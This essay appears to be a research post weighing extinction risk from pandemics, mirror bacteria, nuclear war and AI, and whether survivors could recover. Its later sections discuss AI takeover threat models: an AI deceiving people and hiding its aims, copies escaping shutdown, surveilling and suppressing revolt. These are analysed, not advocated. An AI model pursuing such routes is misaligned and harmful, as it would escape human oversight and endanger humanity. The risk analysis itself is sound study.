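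Our species has survived natural disease for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If disease had a one in 1,000 chance of ending it in any given century, the chance of surviving all 3,000 would be only about 5 percent, so the natural risk is probably lower than one in 1,000 per century. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a plague that had killed everyone. Early humans also lived in small, scattered groups, whereas an infection can now cross an ocean in a day. But modern people have medicine and know how diseases spread, so it isn't obvious whether these changes have made natural plagues more or less dangerous to the species.

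Infectious disease contributed to about 4 percent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, usually alongside other causes. Disease is most likely to wipe out a species that is already rare, or one that keeps catching the infection from another source. Humans are numerous, but an infection that could persist without human carriers would be more worrying, because it wouldn't die out when few people were left to infect.

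No epidemic in this history was designed to kill as many people as possible. Natural selection favours strains that spread. Killing the host doesn't in itself help a strain spread, and often the strain does better if the host stays alive and keeps meeting people. A deliberate attacker might want deaths for their own sake, and so might try to create a pathogen that evolution would have no tendency to produce. No natural plague has come close to killing everyone, but that doesn't establish a limit on how many people an engineered one could kill.

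But an attacker who wants a catastrophe may be unable to cause one, as Aum Shinrikyo's record shows. An engineered pathogen would also keep evolving after its release, beyond its makers' control, and the versions that spread best might be less deadly than the original. History is strong evidence that some people would survive a natural pandemic, but much weaker evidence that any would survive an attack by a highly capable adversary. RAND's researchers tried to determine directly whether technology could allow such an adversary to succeed.

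### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and then looked for one.

The researchers considered only nuclear war, biological pathogens and changes to the climate, three threats that people commonly regard as existential. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of society or a catastrophe that left survivors. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how likely an attack is, and it can't show whether humanity might lose control in some other way.

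RAND's conclusion about nuclear war was its most reassuring. The team thought some people would survive even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team also judged that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. They could find "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). That doesn't make a nuclear war started by AI unlikely. The report examined three ways one could start: governments putting AI into the chain of decision, AI deceiving the people in charge, and AI taking control of weapons without permission. The Existential Risk Observatory's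 reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), points out that RAND treats the second and third as serious risks.

The team couldn't determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility", according to the report as quoted by The Sociable. The main obstacle to extinction they identified was that isolated communities would survive the first wave of disease. In a separate summary, Vermeer goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Extinction could still be very improbable under either description, since neither sets a minimum probability.

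The climate finding was in some ways the most alarming. The RAND researchers thought people would survive an acceleration of ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But they judged deliberately heating the planet with far more powerful greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat", though they weren't sure what AI would contribute to it. They said this scenario might falsify their hypothesis, so the study may contain a counterexample to the claim it is often cited for, that humans would survive anything AI could do.

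They also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It would need extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would need to keep operating without people to maintain it, because further action would be necessary after society had begun to collapse.

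The fourth requirement matters because the first wave of disease might leave some communities untouched. To kill everyone, somebody or something would have to keep working against those survivors after power stations and supply chains had stopped. Vermeer thinks it plausible that developers could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to. According to the report, though, the infrastructure that today's AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

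The list describes an AI acting for itself, so it needs some changes to apply to misuse by a small group. People who wanted everyone dead would supply the objective, and their AI wouldn't need to deceive them. But they would still face the fourth requirement in another form. If they died along with their victims, they couldn't go after any communities they had missed. If they planned to survive, they could, but they would have no reason to kill literally everyone, since their own group would remain.

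### How far the verdict can be trusted

The failed search is limited evidence because only three people carried it out, and they looked at only three kinds of threat. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that they gave no reason why a future AI, perhaps far more intelligent than they are, would limit itself to those three. It also argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does, but that is a separate question from how many people would survive.

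One commenter on the reply defends RAND by arguing that an AI would still have a limited set of tools, so a critic should start by naming one that RAND missed. This is a fair demand of someone who claims that AI definitely could kill everyone, but less fair of someone who claims only that nobody knows, because a person can reasonably doubt that a list is complete without being able to add to it. RAND's hypothesis was also easy to defend in one respect, because it held that no scenario was *conclusively* an extinction threat, and hardly any claim about future technology can be conclusive.

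RAND concluded that extinction wouldn't be plausible in its three scenarios unless an actor deliberately sought it. This doesn't cover every way humans could die out. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, for instance, people starve because machines outbid them for land, though nobody intends it. RAND didn't test that story, which may be unlikely.

The *Los Angeles Times* column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) makes the study sound more definite than it is. It reports that the researchers acknowledged that extinction threats couldn't be ruled out but thought they probably should be. This seems to conflict with the team's finding on pathogens, which was that it could not determine whether the risk was likely. The column also quotes a stronger and more general criticism from Vermeer, who thinks predictions of extinction from AI are "better understood as prophecies" than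 as forecasts because they all rest on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Confident predictions of survival have the same problem, because nobody can test the assumption that no future pathogen would reach every isolated community.

Other experts have judged differently which threats could cause extinction. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel of dozens of specialists, identified 17 leading threats and said two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, had "extinction potential" this century. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission's examples of malicious use include designing biological weapons. Pandemics are also among the 17 threats, but the commission didn't give them that label. The Lancet's editors called the likelihood of both extinction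 threats low.

The commission and RAND disagree about nuclear war. The commission warns that the resulting famine would affect every region, even those far from the fighting. That is a reason to expect an enormous death toll, but such a famine could still leave survivors in every region. RAND's argument more directly addresses whether the last few people would survive. Their views on engineered disease are closer than they first appear, since both leave open the possibility of extinction and neither shows that it is likely.

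### Mirror bacteria, the most discussed exception

Most reasons for expecting survivors assume that people spread the disease. Scientists' warnings about mirror bacteria have drawn so much attention partly because these bacteria might not need people to spread.

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed shape. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) compares such a molecule and its mirror image to a pair of hands, which have the same parts but don't line up when one is laid on top of the other. Life on Earth mostly uses one version of each molecule. Its proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed, but none exists.

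In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, and published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recounts that several of them had considered making such organisms a worthwhile long-term goal until they studied the dangers. Their change of mind makes the warning harder to dismiss as the view of people who always opposed the research.

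Much of biology depends on shape. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and may fail to notice mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and predatory microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to recognise them. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a 2026 RAND report, describes the fear that even a few mirror bacteria could multiply throughout natural ecosystems and cause fatal infections.

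If that happened, distance from other people would offer much less protection. A community can turn away visitors who might carry influenza, but it can't easily separate itself from the soil, water, plants and animals around it. In the survival formula, the share of people never exposed could keep falling long after human travel had stopped. Damage to crops and livestock could also kill people who were never infected. Isolation might still give people more time, though nobody knows how much.

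Everything in that account is conditional, because nobody has observed how a complete mirror organism behaves, and scientists disagree about several parts of it. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients, because much of the food around it would have the opposite handedness. The scientists who issued the warning accept this disadvantage but think a sufficiently robust organism might overcome it. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), a Russian-language article from 2026, reports that, according to British scientific advisers, the reversed structure might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. The article reasonably concludes that the claim that mirror bacteria would certainly destroy all life on Earth goes too far.

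The timing is also uncertain. The 2024 warning estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major advances. The World Health Organization has given a similar estimate, according to kz24.news. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for RAND, puts it at perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Progress in AI could shorten that. So mirror bacteria don't show that a small group could kill everyone today, but they do count against any claim that no future organism could threaten isolated people.

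Mirror life could also be an exception to RAND's 2025 conclusion that extinction would have to be intentional. The scientists who warned about it worry about accidental release as well as deliberate use. If their worst case is biologically possible, a laboratory accident could cause a disaster beyond the means of most deliberate attackers.

The official advice so far is mostly to prevent anyone from creating mirror bacteria. The 2024 group said that nobody should create them unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that self-replicating mirror cells could, in some scenarios, spread among people or through the environment with potentially catastrophic results. RAND's strategy report recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, on shared risk assessments and common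 limits on research, and then add monitoring and verification. It argues against waiting for warning signs, because there may be few, and containment might already be impossible by the time the first experiment succeeds.

Such limits wouldn't have to stop all work on mirror molecules. Individual molecules can't reproduce, and some may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The Straits Times article recommends allowing that work, restricting research aimed at creating a living mirror cell, and screening orders for synthetic genetic material. Even people who doubt the worst case can support most of these measures, since the benefits of a complete mirror organism are speculative and the harm could be irreversible. Scientists and specialists in biosecurity and regulation discussed the subject at an international conference in Singapore in September 2026.

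### Demographic fact and technological judgement

About 8.2 billion people live across nearly every kind of land environment. If a thousandth of them are never exposed to a disease, about 8.2 million people will not die of it, regardless of advances in biology or AI.

Census figures show how many people live in remote places, but not how many of them a future disease would fail to reach. If the disease spreads only between people, there is good evidence that some would escape exposure, and reducing the survivors to fewer than 5,000 would be very hard. If a capable adversary kept acting after the first outbreak, there is much less evidence that anyone would escape, and RAND's team was right to leave the question open. For an organism that could live in the wider environment, the answer depends on biology that nobody has yet been able to observe.

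The same distinction applies to lethality. Records of past diseases show what fraction of patients died of each one. Human variation is a good reason to doubt that any disease would kill everyone it infected, but it isn't proof, because no law of demography sets a maximum death rate. When someone says that a pandemic "would leave at least 800,000 people alive", it is useful to ask why mortality would stop at 99.99 percent. If the answer is that some people would never be exposed, the claim depends on which pathogens are possible and what an attacker could do after the first wave.

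## Whether the survivors would recover

If a pandemic left 800,000 people alive, three things could follow. The surviving groups could shrink over the next few decades until nobody was left, a delayed extinction. Their descendants could farm for thousands of years and never rebuild industry. Or they could rebuild slowly, making the disaster terrible but temporary. Only this third outcome would avoid an existential catastrophe.

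Some specialists now worry more about the aftermath of a pandemic than about the pandemic itself. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* (2026), an essay from the biosecurity team of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, concludes that biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly and attributes most of the existential risk to indirect routes, such as a death toll so high that industry never returns, or an AI takeover.

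### Three cases, from half dead to nearly all dead

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) is the most detailed public attempt to trace what would happen to the survivors. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, stopping at the same time for more than six months, and asks whether humanity would then die out within about a generation. She leaves out later catastrophes and centuries of stagnation, so her answers cover delayed extinction but not permanent collapse.

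| Case | Dead | First survivors | Other damage | People she expects to live on | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion | None | Millions to hundreds of millions | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 2 | 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe climate change | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| 3 | 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | Probably tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

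According to a reader's comment on the post, Rodriguez puts the risk of extinction in Case 2 at 1 to 10 percent. She writes that the extra obstacles in Case 3 raise her estimate by 10 to 20 percent over Case 2. If she means percentage points, her estimate for Case 3 would be roughly 11 to 30 percent. These are personal judgements, and she spent only about an hour on some of the questions behind them.

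Case 1 resembles a pandemic that kills half of humanity but destroys no buildings. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. She estimates that if it did, the remaining food and goods would last billions of people only a few months to a year, and she expects people to fight over them until only 10 to 100 million were left. For that many people, the supplies might last up to a decade or more. She calls this time the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, and thinks people would use it to learn how to farm, fish and hunt.

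City dwellers might not learn to feed themselves in time. Rodriguez illustrates this risk with the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 fit, well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. But one to two billion people already live by small-scale farming. Even if only a tenth of them could carry on, more than 50 million people would know how to feed themselves. Survivors would also have knives, lighters, fishing rods and survival manuals.

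Two commenters disagree with her about Case 1, in opposite directions. One thinks the collapse she describes makes little sense, because half the people need half the food and could run the better half of the farms, oil wells and power stations. The other thinks workers would stay away from critical industries during a pandemic this deadly, and industrial civilisation would stop. Case 1 is strong evidence that losing half of humanity wouldn't lead to extinction. Whether industry would keep going depends on how frightened people behave, which nobody has observed at this scale.

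Case 2 is closer to a large nuclear war. Smoke blocks sunlight, and temperatures fall by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5 to 10 degrees in the Southern. The cold would last one to ten years. Rodriguez expects mass starvation in the north, while farming continues in places such as New Zealand and Australia. One reader thinks even a 1 percent estimate of the chance of extinction is too high, since 800 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 1750, and farmers now know how to grow far more food. A pandemic by itself wouldn't darken the sky, so Case 2 applies to an outbreak only if it leads to a nuclear war or accompanies one.

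### Eight hundred thousand people in small groups

In Case 3, extinction becomes a serious possibility because the survivors may be too scattered to sustain themselves. A minimum viable population must be large enough to avoid severe inbreeding and survive bad luck, such as several failed harvests in a row. Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, cite ecological studies that put the short-term minimum at 50 and the long-term minimum at 500.

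These numbers mostly describe genetic health, and falling below them doesn't guarantee extinction. Rodriguez points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases. But 350 people living among others, with doctors and markets, are much safer than the same number alone after a collapse. One commenter notes that biologists normally include natural disasters when they calculate a minimum viable population, which would raise the figure.

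The table below divides 800,000 survivors into equal groups and spreads them evenly over all land except Antarctica. The last column uses Rodriguez's assumptions that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out and that the groups' fates are independent. If each of n groups has a chance p of dying out, the chance that they all die out is pⁿ.

| People per group | Groups | Distance between groups | Against the published minimums | Chance that every group dies out |
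|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80,000 | About 40 km | Below all of them | Practically zero |
| 100 | 8,000 | About 130 km | Above 50, below 500 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 800 | About 410 km | Meets all of them | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 80 | About 1,300 km | Well above | 45% |
| 100,000 | 8 | About 4,100 km | Well above | 92% |

The table makes tiny groups look safest because it gives every group the same 99 percent chance of dying out. A group of ten that never met anyone else would almost certainly die out. If each such group had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting, the chance of human extinction would be 45 percent even with 80,000 groups. For a group of 100,000, 99 percent is very pessimistic. Rodriguez would go no higher than 80 percent for groups that size, which gives a 17 percent chance of human extinction, and no higher than 90 percent for groups of 10,000, which gives about 1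 in 5,000.

If the survivors start out in groups of ten, a hundred groups from an area somewhat larger than England and Wales would have to come together to form a community of 1,000. Rodriguez thinks many would manage this within a generation, because people would gather around water, roads and abandoned cities. She expects some cars to run for the first five to ten years, although a commenter objects that petrol goes bad within months. Her main worry is that groups might avoid one another for fear of infection, but she finds it hard to believe that thousands of groups would all do so for a whole generation.

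How people survived would also affect the size of the groups. If the disease reached everyone and one person in 10,000 was resistant, a town of 50,000 would have about five survivors, probably strangers, and a city of 10 million would have about 1,000. But if the disease never reached the survivors, they would mostly live in whole villages and islands, and would still have their families, tools and local knowledge. The same total of 800,000 would then have much better prospects.

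The assumption of independence matters even more. A drought in one region doesn't affect a group on another continent, which is why having many groups helps so much. But some dangers, such as a disease that persists everywhere in the environment, could threaten all of them together. If there is a chance c that a shared danger kills every group, then:

chance of extinction = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If 800 groups each have a 99 percent chance of failing and face no shared danger, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.03 percent. If c, the chance of a shared danger that ends every group, is 5 percent, the total rises to just over 5 percent, and adding thousands more groups barely lowers it. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculations would be too optimistic if the groups' fates were correlated. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors,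 even without damage to the climate or infrastructure.

### What earlier disasters can tell us

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the years after 1347. Many villages emptied, but states, towns and trade carried on, and surviving labourers could often demand better wages. Europe's population took well over a century to recover. According to one of Rodriguez's commenters, neither this plague nor smallpox in the Americas caused food production per survivor to break down.

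This is good evidence about Case 1, because the proportion of deaths was similar, but much weaker evidence about Case 3. A town that lost half its people would probably still have some blacksmiths, but a country where only one in 10,000 people survived might have nobody who could repair a power station. Most medieval Europeans also grew food for a living, unlike most people in rich countries today.

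The 90 percent loss among the indigenous peoples of the Americas matches the death toll in Case 2. Many millions of their descendants are alive today, so the survival claim held. But their recovery was very different from Europe's after the Black Death because they were also being conquered. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, and Spanish forces and their many indigenous allies captured the city the following year. Later generations had to rebuild under rulers who took their land and labour. Because disease, war and forced labour occurred together, nobody can say how well these societies would have recovered from disease alone.

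Small isolated populations have sometimes lasted a very long time. Turchin and Green cite the people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who reject contact with outsiders and apparently came through the 2004 tsunami unharmed. They suggest that if the rest of humanity disappeared, the islanders might continue living as they do now. Their survival would prevent extinction but wouldn't bring back industry.

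Other isolated populations failed. Norse farmers settled Greenland in the late tenth century and lasted more than 400 years, but their settlements were empty by the end of the fifteenth. Some inhabitants may have left by ship, but survivors of a global disaster could do that only if they had somewhere better to go. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, in the Arctic, long after they had vanished from the mainland, but died out there too in about 2000 BC. An isolated refuge can save a species from one danger without keeping it alive indefinitely. We also know more about the groups that lasted than about those that failed early and left few traces, so the record probably makes isolation look safer than it was.

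### From farming back to industry

Returning to today's population could take many centuries. If 800,000 people increased by 1 percent a year without interruption, they would need about 925 years to reach 8 billion. At 0.1 percent a year, which is closer to the pace before modern medicine, they would need more than 9,000 years. They could rebuild industry long before then, but a small population has fewer people to spare from growing food.

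Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, considers whether survivors could repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions. She concludes that they could industrialise again, but perhaps much more slowly than the first time, because some resources would be harder to get and people would have to relearn a great deal. She has since marked the research as outdated. Survivors would have the advantage of knowing that industrial technology is possible, and they could study its remains.

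One reason to doubt that survivors would recover is that industrialisation seems to have begun only once, while farming arose separately in several parts of the world. That might mean industry depends on unusual luck. Replying to the philosopher Karim Jebari's argument, Aird (2020) tentatively suggests in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* that industry spread too quickly for other societies to develop it for themselves. This weakens the argument from a single origin, but as Aird says, it doesn't show that recovery is likely.

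A society could also recover its technology and still be a bad place to live. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026) challenges the view of the philosophers Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill that collapse would probably leave the world with worse values and less democracy. The essay counts about four independent origins of democracy and concludes that a rebuilt civilisation would probably keep or regain it. But the count comes from a list of 74 civilisations that an AI model compiled and scored, with only a quick human check, and the essay rightly calls it weak evidence. It also warns that a recovering world might be more vulnerable to permanent global totalitarianism.

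### Islands that might keep civilisation going

Recovery would be much easier if one modern country never collapsed. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 sovereign island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land border. It used published data in nine domains covering each country's location, population, resources and society. Australia scored highest, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. The rest scored much lower, including rich countries such as Japan and Malta.

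According to the University of Otago, where Wilson works, Australia ranked first because it produces far more food and energy than it needs. The researchers left out smaller populations because they wanted a refuge that could restart a technological civilisation, and they thought a larger population was more likely to succeed. They advise New Zealand to rehearse closing its borders quickly, since a refuge fails if the disease arrives first. The ranking didn't measure how fast each country could close its borders.

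A later version used 14 factors, including education, military capability and health security. Newswise gives its top five as Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba, so the same three countries led. The researchers also examined how the islands fared early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic tested their border controls, but the disease killed only a small percentage of the people it infected, and ships still brought in fuel and medicine.

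*Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) suggests that some Southern Hemisphere islands might survive such a disaster and help restart civilisation elsewhere, though they would have to withstand its cascading effects. Ships might stop coming after a global collapse, and even a country with plenty of food could then run short of fuel for the tractors and lorries that produce and deliver it. New Zealand, for example, closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports its refined fuel. Survivors would also need spare parts, medicines and computer chips, which few countries can make alone. A country high in the rankings would start in a good position, but its industry could still run down once trade stopped.

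Turchin and Green, by contrast, think the best population for an island refuge is only 100 to 1,000 people, because a larger one is harder to govern and to quarantine. Such a refuge might preserve the species, but it would have too few people for modern industry. Their ideal island is remote, fertile and geologically stable, with its own energy, high ground and a harbour. They think only a few of the Earth's million or so islands may qualify.

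Even those islands would have weaknesses. Tsunamis, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and landslides can devastate an island, and a small community has nowhere else to go. Turchin and Green also conclude that distance doesn't fully protect islanders from disease or attack. They put more trust in the number and variety of islands than in any single one. Rodriguez reasons similarly about scattered groups, and both arguments assume that the groups won't all fail together.

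### If someone wants to keep the survivors down

Most of this literature assumes that nobody is trying to stop the survivors from recovering. Rodriguez does consider fighting between groups of survivors, including with weapons of mass destruction. She thinks such weapons are unlikely to kill all the survivors, partly because a group that can barely feed itself would struggle to use them, especially against people scattered across the world. This is reasonable if every society has collapsed, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who still has working factories, transport and communications.

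In one of Turchin and Green's scenarios, an army of military drones turns on people, and the inhabitants of a remote island survive long enough for the drones to run out of fuel and ammunition. This assumes that nobody resupplies the drones. Turchin and Green also warn that a hostile AI that at first left small, remote groups alone might later decide to attack them.

An enemy of this kind is a shared danger, the c in the earlier formula. After a natural disaster, each year survived usually makes the next one safer, because the climate recovers, the disease may die out and people learn to farm. But a rate of loss that looks survivable for a year can be fatal if an enemy sustains it. If an enemy eliminated 10 percent of the remaining groups every year, 800 groups would fall to about 280 after ten years, four after fifty and probably none after a century. The 10 percent is invented, and real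 groups might multiply or the enemy might lose interest.

Survivors would also face a conflict between safety and recovery. In Rodriguez's account, they recover by finding one another, trading and settling in larger communities. Under a hostile power, their best protection might be to stay few and insignificant, which would prevent them from rebuilding. They could avoid extinction for centuries this way while civilization remained permanently collapsed.

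None of this applies if the attackers die in their own pandemic. Rodriguez's analysis then fits well, and extinction would be unlikely with hundreds of thousands of survivors in intact communities. Her estimates are of little use if the attackers remain in power.

A population can recover in number and still lose control of its land, as happened on Easter Island in the Pacific. The islanders had lived in isolation for centuries when slave raiders from Peru took well over a thousand of them in the 1860s. Smallpox followed, and by 1877 only 111 islanders remained, near the bottom of Rodriguez's range for a viable population. Their descendants now number in the thousands. But Chile annexed the island in 1888, and for much of the next 65 years a sheep company ran most of it while the islanders had to live in a single settlement.

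## What it would take for humanity to stop being a threat

The Easter Islanders recovered in number, but they had no way to make Chile leave, so they were no longer a threat to the people who ruled them. We can't tell from a death toll whether humanity as a whole has reached the same position, because a population's size doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

### Four capacities

Suppose an AI, or a small group with an obedient AI, has taken power. People could still threaten that power by using force, by withholding something it depends on, such as work, taxes or obedience, or by building a rival AI. If they can do none of these today, they could reorganise and do them later.

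| Capacity | Why living people might lack it | How it might outlast mass death |
|---|---|---|
| Using force | Someone else controls the weapons | A few military units survive with theirs |
| Withholding what the ruler needs | The ruler has a substitute | The ruler still needs the few skilled workers left |
| Building a rival AI | People have no chips, power supply or expertise | A working data centre and its staff survive |
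| Reorganising later | The ruler breaks up every attempt | Scattered communities keep their knowledge and have time |

About 72 million people lived in Japan in late 1945, but they had no army, because the Allies were disbanding it. People can also lose the use of force when a government no longer needs human soldiers and police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that security forces can refuse orders, and that a government that badly mistreats them or their communities risks a coup. In Moscow in August 1991, elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. Replacing soldiers and police with machines that always obeyed would remove this check without anyone having to die.

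Much the same is true of people's power to withhold cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens largely because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to answer less to their people. If machines can do people's jobs as well and as cheaply, people lose the power to strike even though no one has died. Mass death could even strengthen the survivors' power for a while, as it did for labourers after the Black Death, if whoever ruled still needed human skills.

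People who think humans themselves would pose little threat to a superintelligence still worry that humans could build a rival to it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might be a real problem for the first. But building one takes advanced chips, a lot of electricity and trained engineers, so eight hundred million subsistence farmers couldn't do it, and neither could the citizens of a rich country if the ruler controlled every large data centre.

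The capacity to reorganise is probably the hardest to destroy. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and Poland regained independence only in 1918. Several uprisings failed in that time, but Poles kept their language and the idea of a Polish state, and they were ready to rebuild it when the First World War brought down all three empires. To end this capacity, a ruler would have to keep preventing such recoveries for as long as people survived.

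Killing everyone would end all four capacities at once, but a ruler could end each of them without doing so.

### The Rotterdam comparison

In its reply to RAND's research on how hard it would be to kill everyone, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that taking power could require very little killing. It says that those who seize power over a territory seldom kill all its inhabitants, and instead show enough strength to convince people that resistance is pointless.

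Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, which destroyed the city centre and killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands then surrendered. The bombing had killed about one in 7,800 of the country's 9 million people. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people, far fewer than would die in any of the extinction scenarios RAND studied.

The Observatory adds that a ruler who has won control can cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed it chooses. A commenter on the reply objects that losing control wouldn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing the last survivors. The Observatory answers that whoever controls a population can do what they like with it, even with simple technology, as many genocides have shown. The Observatory is right that people who survive the first attack could still be killed later.

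The later history of the Netherlands supports that point. More than 200,000 Dutch people died in the war, most of them after the surrender. They included about three quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews, whom the occupiers found and deported with the help of Dutch population records and officials.

But the figure of 0.013 percent exaggerates how easily a population gives in. More than 2,300 Dutch soldiers also died during the invasion. More importantly, Germany had invaded four days before the bombing, with about 750,000 men and 759 tanks against 280,000 Dutch soldiers and one tank. The bombing hastened a defeat that was already close, and German troops were in the country to enforce the surrender.

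Without an invading army, bombing has often failed to break resistance. Britain fought on after German air raids in 1940 and 1941 killed about 43,000 civilians, roughly 0.09 percent of its population and seven times the Dutch share. An AI that could kill a million people but couldn't occupy any territory might unite its enemies by attacking.

The occupation also depended on local cooperation. Dutch civil servants, police and railway staff mostly stayed at their posts, which allowed Germany to run the country with relatively few of its own people. But refusing to cooperate had limits, because the Germans could replace some workers and cut off food the Dutch needed. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944 to help the Allied advance, the Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains and blocked food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. The blockade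 was partly responsible for the famine that winter, which killed about 20,000 people.

Finally, the German occupation lasted only five years. The Dutch government had escaped to London, and Allied armies outside Germany's reach freed the country by May 1945. The comparison is good evidence that a population can lose control while nearly everyone in it is still alive, but not that the loss would be permanent.

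### What would make a surrender permanent

A surrender is more likely to last if nobody outside the ruler's territory can come to the rescue. The Dutch had allies with factories and armies. If an AI had power everywhere, people would have no such allies, unless another AI took their side.

The ruler's regime would also have to remain stable. Dictators die, their heirs quarrel and their officials change sides. An AI doesn't grow old, and backup copies could protect it against accidents, so it might never need a successor. But copies that worked on different tasks might develop different goals, and several AIs that had seized power together could later fight over it. Human rulers with obedient AI would still age, although they could try to bind their successors by building their wishes into the AI.

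The ruler would need to manage without its subjects' willing cooperation and notice preparations for revolt early enough to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make such surveillance far more thorough and let states predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect.

All this would have to work for a very long time. If a ruler has the same chance q of losing power each year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − q)ᵗ. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of lasting 500 years is below 1 percent, while at 0.01 percent it is about 95 percent. So a tyranny that looks secure may still be temporary, and calling a takeover permanent means claiming that the yearly risk would become extremely small. Advanced AI is the main reason to think this possible, since it might remove several of the usual causes of collapse at once.

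### Whether AIs could outfight everyone

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if they tried. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, so his claim could be true even if nobody died.

Many earlier arguments relied on a superintelligence that could invent weapons no human had thought of. Karnofsky thinks AI with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough, because there could be so much of it. He imagines a system, first built in about 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He uses estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year.

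That workforce would be over 100 times the size of the U.S. armed forces and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

These workers would exist only on servers, which people could shut down. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects that a population of several hundred million would find some way to obtain computers that humans couldn't shut down, and would build up its strength from there. This is the least certain step in the argument, because until the AIs had machines that could fight, build and make repairs, they would need people to do these things for them.

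Karnofsky also asks readers to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and he leaves the reasons they might want this for later essays. He thinks a balance of power between human institutions wouldn't help in that case, because the AIs on every side would be working together. Without that assumption, a vast population of AIs might work for thousands of rival companies and governments and obstruct any takeover attempt.

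He argues that humanity loses the ability to win by force because the other side has grown. An estimate of how many people would survive an attack can't show this, since the human population might not have changed.

### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", a way of losing control that requires no attack, plot or sudden jump in what AI can do.

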